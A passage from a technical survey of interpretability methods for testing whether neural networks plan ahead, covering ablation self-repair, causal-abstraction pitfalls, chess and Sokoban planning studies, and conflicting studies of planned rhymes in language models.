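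Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S becomes S′ and nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it changes the normalization scale from S to S′ with S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero can distort the scale more than replacing it with an output from another text, so they recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed.

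With a planned rhyme, later layers might restore the rhyme after a researcher has ablated it at the line break, perhaps by reading the cue word again. The ablation would then have little effect even if the network normally relied on the line break. Freezing all the later components isn't a solution, because the plan can reach the last word only through them. There are three better options:

- Ablate the suspected backup at the same time. If the rhyme disappears only when both are missing, either one can supply it. The attention-blocking experiment on Gemma3 27B showed this pattern for the cue word and the line break.
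- Compare the backup's output before and after the first ablation. If it grows, the network is repairing the damage. If it stays the same, the network may have had two working copies from the start.
- Replace the rhyme instead of removing it. A backup that responds to missing information may not respond when another rhyme is present.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation should still reveal many important components. But self-repair can reduce the measured effect of an ablation, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, and comparisons between components with similar effects are unreliable.

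### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some researchers test a whole algorithm instead of a single direction. The algorithm might be "find the cue's sound, choose a rhyme, write towards it". They look for a map φ that converts the network's activation into the algorithm's variables, and test it by exchanging one variable between runs:

1. Convert the activations from both runs with φ.
2. Replace the recipient's value for the planned rhyme with the donor's.
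3. Convert the result back with the inverse of φ, and let the network continue.

**Interchange accuracy** is the share of cases in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same exchange. High accuracy seems to show that the network implements the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this fails if the map φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's steps itself, as an oversized probe can.

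In experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the two-name task in language models with random weights. Researchers also found such maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Someone using these maps could produce false evidence that an untrained network plans its rhymes.

Restricting φ to linear maps avoids this result, but it could also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two risks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found an example in small recurrent networks. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but failure to find one does not rule out a plan.

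A researcher who uses a nonlinear map should fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report accuracy for both networks. Showing how accuracy changes with the map's complexity would also help. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for perfect accuracy fell as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be more informative than its best accuracy.

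**More than one correct answer.** Even simple maps may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found:

- several parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly
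- several consistent interpretations of a single part
- more than one algorithm with perfect interchange accuracy
- several locations for the same algorithm

A search that stops at the first explanation that perfectly matches the network would miss any others that match equally well. Large language models may have even more competing explanations, but nobody can check them all. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or only good enough to predict and control the network.

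For planned rhymes, a good interchange score for the claim that the network chooses a word at the line break does not rule out that it stores a sound there and chooses the word later. The two accounts predict different results when the donor and recipient share a sound but usually lead to different words. If no available intervention can distinguish them, it is safer to claim only what both imply, that the line break carries information that affects the rhyme.

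### Choosing the best result and reporting it

Reporting only the best of many results is misleading for interventions, as it is for probes. Researchers have even more choices with an intervention, because they can vary the feature, strength and number of heads as well as the layer and position.

Suppose patching has no effect at any site, and the donor's rhyme appears by chance in 5% of lines. A researcher patches 320 sites (32 layers at 10 positions) and samples 100 lines for each. If the results are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one site will reach 12% or more. If the researcher reported only that site, patching it would appear to more than double the rate of the donor's rhyme. On new lines, the rate would fall back to about 5%.

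Searching for a direction with gradient descent carries the same risk, because gradient descent also selects the best option. Makelov and colleagues tested this by fitting directions to sentences with only two names. The directions had a much larger effect on those sentences than on sentences with new names and wording. In the main experiment, they avoided the problem by testing on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used.

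Intervention experiments can use the same training, validation and test split as probes. A researcher would calculate the directions on the training set, choose the layer, position and strength on the validation set, and use the test set only for the final score. Both lines of a matched pair should be in the same set, and if the claim is about rhyme in general, the researcher should hold out whole rhyme sounds. Uncertainty should be calculated over prompt pairs.

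If there are too few prompts for three sets, the researcher can repeat the selection inside each of several splits, as with probes. Publishing the results for every site also helps, because a real planning site will often have neighbours that work too. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, interventions at the line break became effective over a range of layers. A single high score surrounded by scores near zero is more likely to be chance, although a narrow mechanism could produce the same pattern, and the researcher can use fresh data to distinguish the two.

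### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A patch along one direction works, but replacing the whole component does nothing | Subspace illusion | Remove the part that later layers cannot read, then repeat the search with random weights |
| The donor's subject or cue word appears along with its rhyme | Correlated content | Use donors that share the subject and rhyme sound but usually lead to another word |
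| The outcome changes only under a very strong intervention | Activation outside the normal range | Compare it with natural activations, and add the unusual part by itself to other inputs |
| The intervention works on some prompts and has unrelated effects on others | Hidden pathway | Check which units become active only after the intervention, and test more contexts |
| A component has a large direct effect, but ablating it changes little | Self-repair | Hold the normalisation scale fixed, and ablate the suspected backup as well |
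| A nonlinear map fits perfectly, but a linear one fits badly | Over-flexible map, or information stored nonlinearly | Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network |
| Two different algorithms fit equally well | No unique explanation | Find an intervention for which they predict different outputs |
| One site stands out among many | Selection | Fix the site and strength, then test them on new prompts |
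| The logit difference moves a lot, but few outputs change | Weak effect, or one of several components that share the work | Count changed outputs, and patch the related components together |

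## The whole procedure applied to game-playing networks

Planning is easier to test in games than in text. A board position is a complete and exact state, a strong engine can usually identify the best continuation, and a researcher can design a position in which one extra pawn makes a different move best. In text, by contrast, a couplet has no single best ending, and changing its cue tends to change its meaning too. Two studies, one of chess and one of Sokoban, used these advantages to test claims about planning with both probes and interventions.

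The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines only the network, which takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers guessed that it would represent a future move at the squares the move involves, and they could patch the activations one square at a time.

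### Selecting and altering chess positions

The researchers wanted positions that Leela could solve but simple pattern recognition probably could not. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate.

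They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller chess network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move was fairly predictable in principle.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. For patching, each one needed a slightly different position in which the original first move was no longer good. A program found these as follows, where the log odds of a move with probability p are log[p/(1 − p)]:

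1. Add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move another piece to an empty square. A typical position yields a few hundred candidates.
2. Keep the candidates in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
3. Discard those that lower the small network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, because they often spoil the move in an obvious way.
4. Discard those that make the position much better for the player, because another move may simply have become stronger.
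5. Choose the candidate that changes the small network's predictions least.

The differences that remain after this procedure affect Leela's output but hardly change a weaker network's. Researchers could try the same idea on text by choosing pairs of prompts that produce similar outputs from a small language model but different outputs from a large one.

### Patching the square of a later move

The researchers patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original position, one square and layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect. The third move's target square (the square the piece moves to) became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target square had the largest effect in the last layers.

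At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the best first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, used as a control, had an average effect of only 0.55.

They then patched attention heads. Head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. It often attended from the first move's target square to the third move's, so it seemed to bring information about the third move to the place where the network scores the first. Setting only the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

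Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, the "rook heads" might compute what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

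### A probe for pairs of squares

To test whether the activations identify the third move, the researchers used a **bilinear probe**, which scores a pair of activations instead of a single one. Its form copies the way an attention head compares two positions. If t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, then, leaving out a bias term,

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(Uh_y) · (Vh_t₁)]

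where h_y is the activation at square y. The learned matrices U and V each reduce an activation from 768 values to 32, and the dot product of the results is the score for that pair of squares. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will leave.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the third move's target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

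### Controls and missing tests in chess

The comparison with the untrained copy shows that the probe alone doesn't account for all of its accuracy, but the study lacks the stricter baseline from the earlier chess example, a probe given only the board and the first move. The small network's results are some evidence that the third move can't easily be predicted from the board, since it assigned that move a probability of at most 10% even when given the position immediately before it. But the researchers had selected puzzles on which the small network failed, and a classifier trained on such puzzles might do better.

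The interventions also only remove or disrupt information. A replacement test would insert a representation of a different third move and check whether Leela then plays the first move that prepares for it.

The filters favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first and second moves had the same target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and zeroing the 4,095 other weights in head 12 did more damage than zeroing the one that linked the two moves.

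*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divided the puzzles further. Among three-move puzzles, the head mattered most when the first two moves had the same target and the third had a different one. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. When all three targets differed, no single head had a strong effect. The original result is therefore strongest for certain kinds of combination, which Leela might have learned to recognise without working through the moves. According to the follow-up, its results cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

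It also found effects further ahead, for the player's fifth and seventh moves in the line. By the seventh move, patching had only a small effect and probes did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

**Comparing alternatives.** The original study followed a single line of play, so it could not show whether Leela compares several lines. The follow-up searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities, and found roughly 600. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

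This shows that later squares from both lines affect the output, but not necessarily that the network compares them. If two moves each have a probability of 50% and a patch lowers one move's logit by 1, the other move's probability rises to 73% even though its logit hasn't changed. It is best to report each move's logit separately, as with the two words in a logit difference.

### When Leela finds a move but does not play it

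The original study used only puzzles that Leela solved, so it could not show what happens to look-ahead when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read a move from each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the original filters but selecting puzzles where Leela missed the first move.

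They then repeated the main tests. Patching gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and the single attention weight still mattered. The bilinear probe found the third move of the correct line up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Look-ahead therefore also occurs on puzzles that Leela fails to solve. However, the test included only those where Leela gave the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves were on the board.

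A high probe score doesn't show that Leela will follow the line the probe finds. On solved puzzles, the best line is also the one Leela would play, but on forgotten puzzles the two differ, and the probe can still find the best line. In one example, zeroing the attention weight reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the representation had a causal effect, but not enough to make Leela play the move.

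Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the late layers. They steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, using a vector half as long as a typical activation, and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions did much worse, so the result supports their explanation. However, on a general set of puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. It may have made Leela's play bolder in general, which would help on the forgotten puzzles because 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice.

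### A map of future moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

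The researchers gave every square two labels, based on what the agent did in the rest of the level:

- **Agent label:** the direction in which the agent next steps onto the square, or "never"
- **Box label:** the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off the square, or "never"

Together, the labels map the future routes of the agent and the boxes. They don't require the network to store the time of each move, unlike the labels for "the action in five steps", which had worked poorly.

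The smallest probe reads the 32 numbers at one square and uses 160 weights to choose among the five possible labels. A larger one also reads the eight surrounding squares. The researchers trained equivalent probes on the raw board as a baseline. Averaging the paper's F1 scores over the five labels gives these results for the final layer:

| What the probe sees | Agent label | Box label |
|---|---|---|
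| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Adding the neighbouring squares helps the baseline much more than it helps the probes on activations. This suggests that the network stores each part of the map at the corresponding square.

The baseline is weaker than it looks because the raw input for a square describes only what is on that square, while the network's activation there may contain information from the whole board. The researchers also tried 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 probes, but a small nonlinear network given the entire board would be a fairer comparison.

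Probing the agent at different stages of training showed that the map became easier to decode early on, at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation. This comparison partly replaces a test on an untrained network. But the labels depend on the agent's own behaviour, so scores may also have risen because a trained agent is more predictable.

### Giving the agent more time

If the agent builds its plan gradually, the decoded map should improve when the network runs for longer. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The map predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

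They then designed levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In examples with the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the route reached the entrance. This result links the gradual construction of the map to a change in behaviour, which a single probe score could not do.

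The decoded maps also show routes that the agent drops after a few ticks. It may first plan to push two boxes to one target, for example, and then redirect one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the map changed to show a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed in only some of the published examples. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they don't show how often.

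### Inserting a plan with probe directions

A linear probe has one weight vector for each label, and the researchers used these vectors for steering. To make the network represent label k at square (x, y), they added the probe's vector to the activation there:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

They tested this in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in the other it concerned the path of a box:

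| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The direction vector marked only the first square of the long route, but in the published examples the rest of the decoded route changed to match. The chess study did not include this replacement test.

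The random vectors were similar in length to the trained ones, and their results varied widely for the agent's path. Some must have succeeded more than half the time. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the other one. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's. A stricter control would add trained vectors for the wrong directions.

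Another limit is that each set of 200 levels consists of rotations and reflections of 25 designs, and the reported variation is between probes, not designs. In a separate set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without extra time, but adding the right vectors let it solve some immediately. Steering can therefore help the agent as well as make it take a detour.

### From probes to the network's own units

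The original Sokoban study inserted plans but did not test whether the agent needs its own. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tested this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), using a separately trained agent of the same design. They found that individual channels, each holding one number per square, represent future moves in a particular direction, so they could read the plan without a probe.

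Researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute the channels' values from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 non-path channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on the stored plan, and the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

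They also tested steering on 10,000 moves from ordinary levels, counting how often they could make the agent take a different action:

| What they changed | Success for box movement | Success for agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Probe directions | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The probe for agent movement did far worse here than in the levels with two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and they did not exclude cases where it was. A probe's success in specially designed levels can therefore be a poor guide to how often its direction controls ordinary behaviour.

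When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second push in a separate long-term channel until the first is complete. The original labels record only the next push, so they would miss the second.

Finally, the weights between path channels help explain how the agent chooses a route. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar route-extending weights in four other trained networks. In the original network, multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

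This is better evidence of choosing between alternatives than the chess studies, because it identifies a mechanism that removes one route in favour of another. But the competition is local, and it does not show that the agent works out the results of several complete plans and picks the best.

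## Why studies of planned rhymes disagree

Five studies have tried to change the rhyme of a couplet by editing a language model's activations, and they locate the decisive information at three different points in the text. Lindsey and colleagues found it at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies of open models mostly found it at the cue word, and one found it at the token just before the rhyme. Differences in what the researchers changed, where they changed it and what they counted as success explain much of the disagreement.

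### A replication that its author partly withdrew

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Éric Jacopin tried to repeat the Claude result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for a pattern in which a network settles on an answer early, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. Gemma never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time after a couplet that set the pattern. The prompts therefore had four lines, the last unfinished. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage".

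Jacopin tried six methods on Gemma, all at the last token of the prompt:

- inject the transcoder features that were most active on a rhyming prompt
- inject the features whose directions best matched the target word
- inject features that met both conditions
- inject those features at several layers at once
- add the average difference between prompts with two different rhymes
- replace the residual stream with one from a donor prompt

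None of the methods made the target word the top prediction. The average-difference method alone failed in 2,520 trials. The same kind of vector worked on facts, giving "Berlin" a probability of 39.3% where the model normally answers "Paris".

Jacopin then searched all 425,984 features of a Gemma transcoder for those that promoted a single English word, and grouped these by rhyme. For the prompt above, Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected one for "around", intervening at one token at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for every token except the last, where it reached 0.457. On another prompt it reached 0.483. The effect peaked at the last token in 95 of 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme. Most effects were tiny, however. The injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only nine combinations, and stayed below one in a million in 98.

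An appendix compares this 70% peak rate with the 70% reported for Claude, but the two figures measure different things. Jacopin's figure is the share of combinations in which the effect was largest at the last token, while Lindsey and colleagues' is the share of poems in which the model ended its line with the injected word.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* concludes that the six methods, which it describes as working on the residual stream, failed to detect planning, and that only steering with transcoder features revealed it. But four of those six methods also injected transcoder features. For the successful method, Jacopin chose the features differently, also suppressed the original rhyme, and measured the word's probability instead of whether it ranked first.

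The failed patch is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a researcher replaces the last token's residual stream after the final layer with one from a donor run, the network must output the donor run's prediction. A patch that never produces the target word must therefore have been applied at an earlier layer or taken from a run that did not predict that word.

Jacopin revised the paper in July 2026. The first version called the last prompt token "the planning site" and presented the peak there as a replication. In the revision, Jacopin notes that the site in Claude was the line break and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no causal effect in these two models. Jacopin now claims to have replicated only the concentration of the effect at a single position.

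The revision also corrects an analysis that had read the transcoder at the wrong point in each layer. *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin's follow-up from September 2026, reports that three rhyme features that had seemed active at Gemma's last token were exactly zero. The causal results did not depend on this error. Jacopin had also claimed that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, but now calls this a hypothesis. The claim rested on a comparison of two models, with 16 and 26 layers.

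The revised paper still claims that the commitment is irrevocable, based on a test in which Jacopin injected "around" and then pushed towards "back" in layers 23 to 25. Even at twice the strength, the push did not displace "around", whose probability rose slightly. An attention head in layer 21, which Jacopin thinks carries the decision, did not react either, but it could not have, because information does not move down from layer 23 to layer 21. Without a run that injects only "back" in those three layers, we also can't tell whether the commitment blocked the correction or the push was too weak.

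### The five studies compared

| Study | Models | What they changed | Where it worked | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Features for particular words | Line break | Probability of a different last word; lines ending in the injected word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Average difference between rhymes | Cue word in all 23; line break clearly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Lines with the new rhyme |
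| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for rhyme sounds | End of the first line, in the larger models | Lines with the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Whole activation | Cue word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Lines with the donor's rhyme |
| *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Features for particular words | Last token before the rhyme | Probability of the injected word |

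### Changing the cue is not the same as changing a plan

Steering the activation at the cue word may have much the same effect as changing the word itself, and changing the word would usually change the rhyme whether the network plans or improvises.

Maar and colleagues argue that changing the activations at a position can predictably alter the rhyme only if that position represents the planned rhyme. This reasoning does not apply to the cue word, where the network represents the word's sound simply because it has read the word. Steering at the cue usually worked in the lower layers, where one would expect the network to represent the word itself.

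The researchers did rule out a simpler version of this objection. If all the words in a rhyme group ended in the same token, steering might just replace that token. But 51% to 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only test lines whose last word was a single token in every model. The main objection remains, because a network can also represent the sound of a single-token word.

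The regeneration test is a better defence, but a network could also pass it if, a few words before the rhyme, it attended back to the cue.

The objection applies equally to the Qwen-3 couplets, since Hanna and Ameisen describe such a late lookup in their larger models. The objection matters less for the line break, but only four of the 23 models responded strongly there (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B).

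### Why simple steering worked in one study and failed in another

Maar and colleagues used average-difference vectors to redirect rhymes in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, but Jacopin could not do the same in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The most likely reason is that they steered at different positions. Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, before the network had written any of the second, whereas Jacopin steered at the last token before the rhyme, when the network could still attend to the unchanged cue.

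Ma and Rui patched whole activations, one of the methods that failed for Jacopin. When they patched the cue word at every layer, 37% of lines from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 59% from the 1-billion-parameter Llama took the donor's rhyme. Methods that work on the residual stream can therefore redirect rhymes in very small models. When they patched tokens in the second line instead, no lines took the donor's rhyme in any model. They did not test Gemma 2 2B, but in the models they did test, the same method's success depended heavily on the position they patched.

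Jacopin's scoring also made the test harder to pass. A couplet steered towards "-ight" counts as a success if it ends in "night", "light" or "bright", while Jacopin's six methods had to make one particular word the top prediction. Maar and colleagues had much less success when they steered towards a particular word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* partially repeats the original researchers' steering experiment on three models. Steering lowered the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. These results are weak evidence either way. The Llama result came from only six changed outcomes, and a line that stops rhyming has not necessarily gained the intended rhyme. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer about 80% of the way up the network, whereas the original researchers searched every layer and mostly found the cue word easier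 to steer in lower ones.

### Why the line break matters in so few models

The two large comparisons of open models agree more than they first appear to. Both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues also found one in Gemma2 9B, but Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models. In both models, steering at the line break was still slightly less effective than steering at the cue word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme passes from the cue word to the second line without going through the line break.

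**Tokenisation** does not seem to explain why only Gemma models respond. Only Gemma models keep the line break separate from a comma before it, but these include the smaller Gemma-3 models, which showed no effect. The example first lines that Maar and colleagues published also have no comma at the end, so there was nothing to combine with the line break, and the Qwen and Llama models still did not respond strongly there.

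Weak rhyming explains some of the null results but not the important ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, patching even the cue word produced the donor's rhyme in only 1% of lines, so the lack of an effect at the line break reveals little. In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, patching the cue word usually redirected the rhyme, but patching the line break never did.

Size may matter within the Gemma-3 family, but no size threshold holds across model families, because Gemma2 9B responds and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Instruction tuning can't be the cause, since the base versions of the two responsive Gemma models also respond.

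The contrast with Claude is harder to interpret because the studies differ in several other ways. Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words at the line break, while the Gemma results concern rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team also did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. Changing the features for the cue's sound might redirect Claude's rhymes too, so we can't conclude that Claude uses the line break instead of the cue.

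The researchers also found their features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced the planned-word features back from the model's output. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, which favours those that act just before a word appears. To check for features this method might miss, *Planning or Improvisation?* examines every feature active at the line breaks of one prompt for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, none promoted the coming rhyme, compared with 0.28% of the features active at control tokens in the middle of a line. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 1.02% at line breaks and 2.06% at control tokens. This check would miss a plan stored in features that do not directly promote rhyming words. The patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, described earlier, avoids this problem because it uses no features, and it found no effect on the rhyme either.

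Differences between transcoders can look like differences between models. Steering Qwen3-0.6B toward the word "myself" gave that word a probability of 0.0091 with one transcoder and 0.0000015 with another. A comparison between Claude and a small open model, each with its own transcoder, can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the transcoder.

Jacopin's original prompts also differed by stopping just before the rhyme, which left no line to plan. The follow-up let four combinations of model and transcoder write the whole last line. In all 36 runs, injecting the feature raised the target word's probability most at a token inside that line, never at the line break. Prompt length therefore doesn't explain the missing effect in these small models.

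The most plausible reading is that small models mostly attend back to the cue, while Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also pass a rhyme sound through the line break. These five studies provide good evidence of particular words stored at the line break only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its size may be the reason, but no open model of any size has shown the same result.

### An experiment that would decide

The decisive test is to make the cue and the line break disagree. Patching the cue while the network processes the prompt doesn't do this, because the new cue can also change the line break in higher layers. A researcher can avoid this by waiting until the network has processed the whole prompt. While writing the second line, the network reads saved values for the earlier tokens (the keys and values that attention uses), and the researcher can exchange those for one token and leave the rest alone:

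1. Choose pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, and check that the network rhymes reliably with both.
2. Process both prompts and save the values for every token at every layer.
3. Before the second line begins, replace the recipient's saved values for the cue word with the donor's. In a separate run, replace only those for the line break.
4. Let the network write the line, and count both the donor's and the recipient's rhymes.
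5. Repeat the test, but make the replacement after the network has written one word, two words and so on.

| Values replaced | If the network looks back at the cue | If it relies on the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Cue word only | Donor's rhyme | Recipient's rhyme |
| Line break only | Recipient's rhyme | Donor's rhyme |

A mixture of rhymes would suggest that the network uses both tokens. Replacing each token later would show when the network stops depending on it. If replacing the cue after four words still changes the rhyme, the rhyme was not yet fixed at that point.

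Running this test with the same prompts and scoring on Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Gemma2 9B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku would separate the effect of the model from that of the method. The test requires no transcoder, but Anthropic would have to run it on Claude. If Claude's rhymes depended on the line break, the original account would be much stronger. If they depended on the cue, the "green" experiment would show that a word injected at the line break can override how Claude usually chooses a rhyme, but not that Claude normally chooses its rhymes there.
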